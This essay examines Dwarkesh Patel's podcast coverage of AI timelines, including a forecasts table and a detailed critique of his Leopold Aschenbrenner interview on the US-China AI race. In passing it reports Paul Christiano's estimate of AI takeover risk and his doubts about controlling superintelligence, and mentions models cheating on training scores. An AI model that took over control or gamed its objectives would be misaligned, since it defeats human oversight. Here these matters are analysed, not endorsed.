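Patel then interviewed two prominent researchers who had doubts of their own. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, appeared in October 2025. *18th October 2025* (Willison, 2025) summarised his view that the industry's "year of agents" would more likely take a decade, if an agent meant something like an employee or an intern. In November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they learn to new situations.

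In March 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast website listed four posts as its most popular, including Patel's June essay and his interviews with Karpathy and Sutskever. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the show simply repeats company forecasts.

Patel may not have been a sceptic by anyone else's standards. In the June essay he called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome" and admitted he was forecasting "a pretty wild world". A co-author of AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied in the comments that their timelines "aren't that different". Two months before the essay, in the notes to the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel had said he came to that scenario sceptical but highly recommended reading it.

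### How he came to expect superintelligence by 2030

In December 2025, Patel still described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he pointed to the many companies that built practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach was doomed if the labs were close to an AI that learned like a person.

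Eleven months later, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Patel's argument starts with progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel concedes that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions or founding new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a lab mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models. An AI that keeps trying combinations of existing ideas could therefore be more useful there than in mathematics. Once AI can do this research as well as the best people, he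 expects it to make years of progress in a single year.

Patel also argues that the speed-up has begun. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. His other figures came from the companies themselves. Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said that over one summer, its heaviest users among researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 a day, though this doesn't show how much they got out of the AI.

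The charge of endorsing the industry's forecasts fits this essay much better than anything Patel wrote in 2025. He had help from people who already expected rapid progress. He thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, for working on it with him, and took an argument about the history of AI research from Douglas. But he gave his reasons, named his sources, and was skeptical of the companies' motives, describing OpenAI's mathematical results as "side quests" to "hype up future model releases".

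Patel answered objections in a follow-up episode later that month. He told Jim, the reader who had asked about "a real job", that he did use AI all day but that whether his job was real was "debatable". He agreed with much of what Jim was seeing, saying that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". His forecast requires AI to excel only at AI research, because it would then produce models that are good at everything else.

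This is a reasonable answer to Jim, whose experience of an ordinary job is little evidence about AI research. It is also close to what the AI 2027 author had told Patel 17 months earlier, that AI would first speed up research and that learning on the job would follow soon after. Patel still thinks that today's models are poor at learning on the job, but he has changed his mind about how long that will hold them back.

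Cindy Wu raised a harder objection, that training a model towards a goal means turning a vague idea such as "good judgement" into a score the model can't cheat, and collecting data to match. She thought this was most of the work of building AGI and that Patel had skipped it. Patel replied that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, he cited a study he had paid for that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, but the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic data. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so AI might be able to do it too.

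That answers only part of Wu's objection. The study covered public datasets for the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, so it is much less informative about the practice environments for particular jobs that Patel himself had treated as a sign of weakness in December 2025. Tadepalli (2026) found a similar gap in how people were using METR's report. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argued that the report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that this will lead to superintelligence, because models may still need data from other fields that is slow to collect.

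Patel was one of many people who shortened their timelines that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this change was in the right direction but months late, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Three days after the essay, Patel released an interview with Paul Christiano (Patel, 2026). Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and later led AI safety work for the US government. He told Patel that the chance of AIs taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

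He wanted the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China might steal a dangerous system that a lab was trying to hold back, and the lab would then feel unable to slow down. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

No AI company would choose the claim that AI could soon overthrow the government as a sales pitch. It makes the technology sound powerful, but a pause would cost the labs money. Patel mentioned at the start that Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board. He also asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Still, Mowshowitz described the episode as more of a chance than usual for the guest to explain his views and deliver an urgent message.

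The interview did spread the expectation of rapid progress, though a show can do that without helping the industry. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already been shortening his timelines, and in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) he wrote that the episode added "further fuel to this process".

### How the forecasts have fared

The table compares some of the forecasts by Patel and his guests. "Fast" and "slow" describe how soon the speaker expected big changes, not whether the speaker welcomed them, because some of those who expect them soonest, such as Christiano, are also the most afraid of them.

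| Date | Forecast | View | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu: *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (episode title) | Slow | Not due until about 2055; Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040 |
| Spring 2025 | Douglas and Bricken: "reliable computer use agents by the end of next year" (Patel's paraphrase) | Fast | Due this month; agents do much routine computer work, but the full tax job is harder to judge |
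| June 2025 | Patel: even odds by 2032 of AI learning on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | Slow | Not due; Patel now expects superintelligence sooner |
| October 2025 | Karpathy: "AGI is still a decade away" (episode title) | Slow | Not due until 2035 |
| February 2026 | Musk: "In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space" | Fast | Due February 2029 |
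| February 2026 | Amodei: a "country of geniuses in a data center" in one to three years | Fast | Due between February 2027 and February 2029 |
| March 2026 | Terence Tao's episode: "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer" (section heading) | Slow | No date, but it looks much shakier since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Patel: superintelligence "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year" | Fast | Not due |
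| November 2026 | Christiano: "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year", without a slowdown | Fast | Due November 2027 |

Only the forecast about computer-use agents has nearly reached its deadline, though Patel has already accepted that Amodei's 2023 prediction came true. So far, the people who expected fast progress have mostly been closer to right, at least in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. It is still unclear whether AI will soon be as good at everything else.

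Some of these forecasts will be hard to score even when their dates arrive. In 2035, people could still disagree about whether Karpathy's came true because they define AGI differently. And if superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that won't show that Christiano was wrong to give it a one-in-three chance.

The direction of AI progress is also a separate question from its speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" in which AI soon automates AI research, quickly surpasses people and transforms the world shortly afterwards. Each of these claims is about both where AI is heading and how fast and how far it will go. AI could keep improving much as Patel's guests expect and still take decades to change most people's lives.

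Even perfect forecasts wouldn't show that the coverage was balanced. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, Patel will have been right about the most important question he covers, but Paoletta could still say that Patel paid too little attention to what OpenAI owed the public after the Hugging Face hack. If Karpathy is right instead, Patel can point out that he interviewed Karpathy for more than two hours and put Karpathy's forecast in the episode's title.

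People can already judge whether the coverage is one-sided by looking at which guests and subjects Patel chooses. He has aired estimates that AGI will arrive in anywhere from a year or so to 30 years. Judging by his 2026 guests, he has given much less time to people who think the arrival date is the wrong thing to focus on.

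## The Aschenbrenner interview and the US-China race

In June 2024, Patel released an interview of about four and a half hours with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by 2027 and argued that the United States had to reach it well ahead of China. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays making the same case, on the day the episode came out.

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated at the top of his class from Columbia at 19. He worked at the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and then on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said the real reason was a memo he had written about the company's weak security against foreign spies, but OpenAI denied that this was why it fired him.

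In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel introduced his guest as "my friend" and said that Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and the investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. He also named Aschenbrenner, Douglas and Bricken as the three friends who had taught him the most about AI, and said that Aschenbrenner had probably mattered most.

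Four hours into the interview, Patel mentioned that a Future Fund grant of about $20,000 had kept the podcast going for six months after he left college. Neither man said whether Aschenbrenner had helped award it. Stripe also sponsored the show.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

His case had six steps:

1. **AGI arrives by about 2027.** The computing power behind the largest AI models had been growing roughly threefold a year. Aschenbrenner expected this growth and better methods to turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague.
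2. **AGI soon becomes superintelligence.** A company could run the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers and do a decade of research in a year.
3. **The leader gains a decisive military advantage.** In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition crushed Iraq with technology he put at 20 to 30 years ahead. Superintelligence could open a gap like that within a couple of years, and perhaps let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons first.
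4. **China steals and builds.** Its spies could copy a finished model or the research secrets behind it. In ten years it had also added as much electrical power as the whole US grid.
5. **A close race is the most dangerous kind.** A country three months ahead can't afford to stop and make its AI safe. With a secure lead, the United States could slow down when it needed to and offer China a deal that shared the benefits.
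6. **The government has to be in charge.** Start-ups can't keep out a determined foreign state, so he expected a joint project of government and companies, like the one that sped up Covid vaccines.

Aschenbrenner wanted the US to lead largely for the sake of safety, which some summaries of his argument leave out. He also said much of his argument was a prediction rather than what he would have wished for.

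### What Patel challenged and what he let pass

Patel doubted that the lead would be as large as Aschenbrenner hoped. He told a story about Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, who forced Soviet scientists to copy the American atomic bomb even though they had a better design. Patel took this as a sign that rivals tend to invent the same things at about the same time, with or without spies. Aschenbrenner answered that two years "makes all the difference". When Patel said he didn't know if it would be two years, Aschenbrenner said that even six months would matter.

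An hour and a quarter in, Patel questioned the framing. "Why immediately rush into it from a hawkish, competitive perspective?" he asked. Aschenbrenner said a treaty to slow AI development would be unstable. He argued that the nuclear treaties of the 1980s held because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither gained much from a little cheating. With superintelligence, he said, a country that cheated for three months might win outright.

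Patel replied that data centres are easier to monitor than missiles, because satellites can see them and they use enormous amounts of power. He added that a cruise missile could destroy one if its owner cheated. Aschenbrenner answered that this vulnerability would tempt the losing side to strike first. He thought the United States might have to protect its own data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called "a terrible option".

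Aschenbrenner then laid out his plan for the United States to get far ahead of China and offer it a deal. Patel told a funny story about his friend's ambition to buy galaxies, and said there was "a whole bunch of things" he could ask about the plan, including whether the American promise would be credible. Aschenbrenner said AIs would help enforce it, and Patel moved on without pressing him. This was probably Patel's worst omission, because the deal depends on China trusting a country that could by then disarm it, and without the deal the plan is only for the United States to win the race.

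Patel did ask why China wouldn't invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, or blow up an American data centre once it saw it was losing. Aschenbrenner largely agreed that this was a danger. He compared Taiwan to a Cold War Berlin that held all the world's uranium, and said, "God help us all."

Patel pressed Aschenbrenner hardest on the government project, questioning him about it for about 40 minutes. He asked why the most important technology in history should be given to a top-down government if the reason for beating China was to stop a top-down authoritarian system from winning. He said he would worry about Donald Trump controlling superintelligence just as he would about the head of an AI company controlling it. By the end he was "somewhat on the way there", provided progress was as explosive as Aschenbrenner expected.

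These were serious objections, but most of that debate was about who should run the American effort, and the claims about China got less scrutiny. More than three and a half hours in, Aschenbrenner called China "impenetrable" and said he was "really uncertain" how seriously it was taking AGI. Patel said he was "sort of ashamed almost" that he hadn't been there. He didn't ask what this uncertainty meant for the earlier predictions about what Beijing would do. Anyone who stopped listening after two hours would have heard those predictions without learning how little either man knew about the country.

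### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Late in the episode, Patel asked why someone who feared that China would start taking AGI seriously would publish his argument. Aschenbrenner called it "a tough trade-off". He said people were already taking AGI seriously, and that the United States and its allies couldn't prepare for it without broad public understanding.

A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk, said in Fortune's October 2025 profile of Aschenbrenner that many people in the movement were annoyed with him for promoting a race that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". If American officials believe that coming second means defeat, they will hurry. Chinese officials will notice and hurry too, and each side can then cite the other as proof that it was right. The strategist blamed Aschenbrenner, not Patel.

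The journalist Robert Wright takes this further in a conversation about his book on AI in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). He says that if two nuclear powers both think superintelligence will let its owner dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to attack, whether or not the belief is true. Aschenbrenner had described the same incentive to Patel and concluded that America's lead must be overwhelming. But to build that lead, the United States would first have to get through a period in which China could see itself losing and still act to prevent it. Wright would rather slow down and make relations less hostile.

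Other effective altruists objected that Aschenbrenner offered racing as the answer to a danger that racing makes worse. They argued that if superintelligence might kill everyone, the first resort shouldn't be for the good side to build it as fast as possible and hope to control it. One feared that security officials would first learn about the subject from his essays and fixate on the contest with China before hearing about anything else. These commenters were also criticising the essays rather than the podcast.

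This is partly unfair to Aschenbrenner. Better security would lengthen America's lead without making anyone build faster, and he wanted to use some of that lead to work on safety. But he also wanted enormous new data centres in the United States, which China would be unlikely to see as a safety measure.

Mowshowitz reviewed the interview in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He thanked Aschenbrenner for setting out his views in detail and called him "a worthy opponent", but thought Aschenbrenner was dangerously optimistic about controlling superintelligence. He also rejected the idea that US-China cooperation was bound to fail, and suspected that American unwillingness was more likely to prevent it than Chinese unwillingness. He noticed that Aschenbrenner gave little evidence that China would be more reckless than the US.

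The same review weakens the charge that the podcast started a race. Mowshowitz thought Patel had underestimated how much politicians in Washington already wanted to beat China, one of the few goals both parties shared. The first big chip export controls were already 20 months old by the time of the interview. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had packaged ideas that were already common wisdom inside the leading labs. He may still have made the race seem more urgent by giving it a date and saying what the winner would gain.

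It is also unclear how much American talk affects China, which may not have needed Aschenbrenner to persuade it to compete in AI. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a forum discussion, starts from the pseudonymous writer Gwern's worry that the United States might create its own rival. A commenter answered with a 2024 account by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had met investors and technologists in Beijing. Hsu described "quiet confidence" that nothing America did would stop China's rise, in AI or anything else.

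*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who expected AI to match his best work within a year and felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". But Liu was mostly worried about other companies. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) makes a similar point about Silicon Valley, whose leaders say they can't slow down because of China, though the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

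Wright had also criticised Aschenbrenner's essays, along with Amodei's, in Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* He writes about foreign policy but is not a specialist on China or arms control. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, have more of that background. They have since argued, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two have plenty to discuss.

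In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) raises a problem that Patel didn't address. Salib argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Aschenbrenner's offer came close to that, since he wanted a new world order led by the United States. Salib also thinks Washington must apply pressure, using "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

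### The fund

Aschenbrenner also stood to make money if people believed him. According to Fortune, his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, grew to more than $1.5 billion and gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. It buys shares in companies likely to benefit from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers, and bets against industries that might fall behind. The essays could therefore help him by attracting investors to the fund and by encouraging the spending that its investments depended on.

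One former colleague at OpenAI said many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disliked him stoking the race or raising money from AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified". Another thought he had either stopped worrying about the risk of extinction or was arguably being disingenuous. Douglas, a former flatmate, defended the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to back his views with his own money. A spokesperson said nearly all of Aschenbrenner's wealth was in it.

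Aschenbrenner has his own money in the fund, which suggests that he believes what he says but also gives him a reason to keep saying it. Fortune's sources directed most of their criticism at him, but the magazine described the podcast as "tied to the launch" of the fund, which makes Patel part of the publicity.

Patel had told listeners about the fund in the first minute, and he returned to it for about ten minutes near the end. He asked why anyone would start an investment firm if AGI was coming, how it would avoid getting the timing wrong, whether property rights would survive, and why the market hadn't already priced AGI in. These were sensible questions for a prospective investor, but he didn't ask the one that mattered most to everyone else, which was whether a man raising money on the prospect of an AI race was the right person to urge the country to take part in it.

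### What Patel did next

Patel went to China five months later. In *Notes on China* (December 2024), he said he had "no illusions" about understanding the country after two weeks there. He was surprised by how short of money people at Chinese AI labs felt. Moonshot, one of the leading labs, had raised $1 billion, while a single new data centre for Musk's xAI would cost three or four times as much. That didn't fit easily with the idea that China was about to outbuild America, though Aschenbrenner had been talking about what the Chinese state might do once it took AGI seriously.

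Patel cut much of what he had written about AI because he wasn't sure it was right. He suggested that an American president should praise Chinese people and culture in every speech about China, since this would undercut the Communist Party's claim that the West wants to hold the Chinese people back. He also asked readers to suggest guests who could explain how Beijing would make decisions about arms races "at the brink of AGI".

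The search led to some of Patel's 2025 interviews. He and Victor Shih discussed how the Politburo works, who was in charge of AGI, and the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Patel's timestamps for the Arthur Kroeber episode list sections called "We should reconcile with China" and "Communication with China key for AI safety". In Metacast's transcript, Patel opens by asking Kroeber what would be so bad about China becoming as rich as America, and says, "I've never really understood why this is a problem in the first place."

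In November 2026, the discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil included a section called "The adversarial stance on China is dangerous". Patel summarised their shared view as "we should stop antagonizing China" if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty. This nearly reverses Aschenbrenner's order of events, in which the United States first makes sure it will win and then negotiates. Kokotajlo holds this view even though he expects superintelligence as soon as 2027, so short timelines don't have to lead to Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

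Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, has complained that AI policy circles hold only one view on export controls. The Aschenbrenner episode did little to change that, since Aschenbrenner mentioned the controls mainly as background when warning that people were too quick to count China out because of them. Patel has since given opponents of the controls more room, most obviously in the interview with Huang, and he himself put some of their arguments to Amodei. But Huang's position is easy to dismiss because he sells the chips. An opponent with no financial stake would have widened the debate more.

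### Platforming or endorsement?

A host goes beyond giving a guest a platform and endorses the guest when he lends his own credibility, either by telling listeners that the guest's view is right or by vouching for the guest without properly testing an obvious reason for doubt.

Patel didn't endorse the race. He questioned the hawkish starting point, argued at length against a government project, and said "I'm not sure I buy it yet" about the assumption that America would hold the advantage. At the end he partly changed his mind, but with a condition. People who had only read the essays would have missed these objections.

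Patel came much closer to endorsing Aschenbrenner himself. He called him a friend and a teacher, and said how impressed he was that Aschenbrenner could win over influential people at dinner. Patel disclosed the friendship and Aschenbrenner's fund, but never asked whether the fund gave Aschenbrenner a reason to exaggerate.

Patel's defenders can say that an influential argument is better examined in public. Technology executives, investors and security officials did pass the essays around, and Ivanka Trump praised them, but most of that happened after the interview. When Patel recorded it, Aschenbrenner was persuading people in private and was about to make his case publicly, so the episode both examined his argument and helped launch it.
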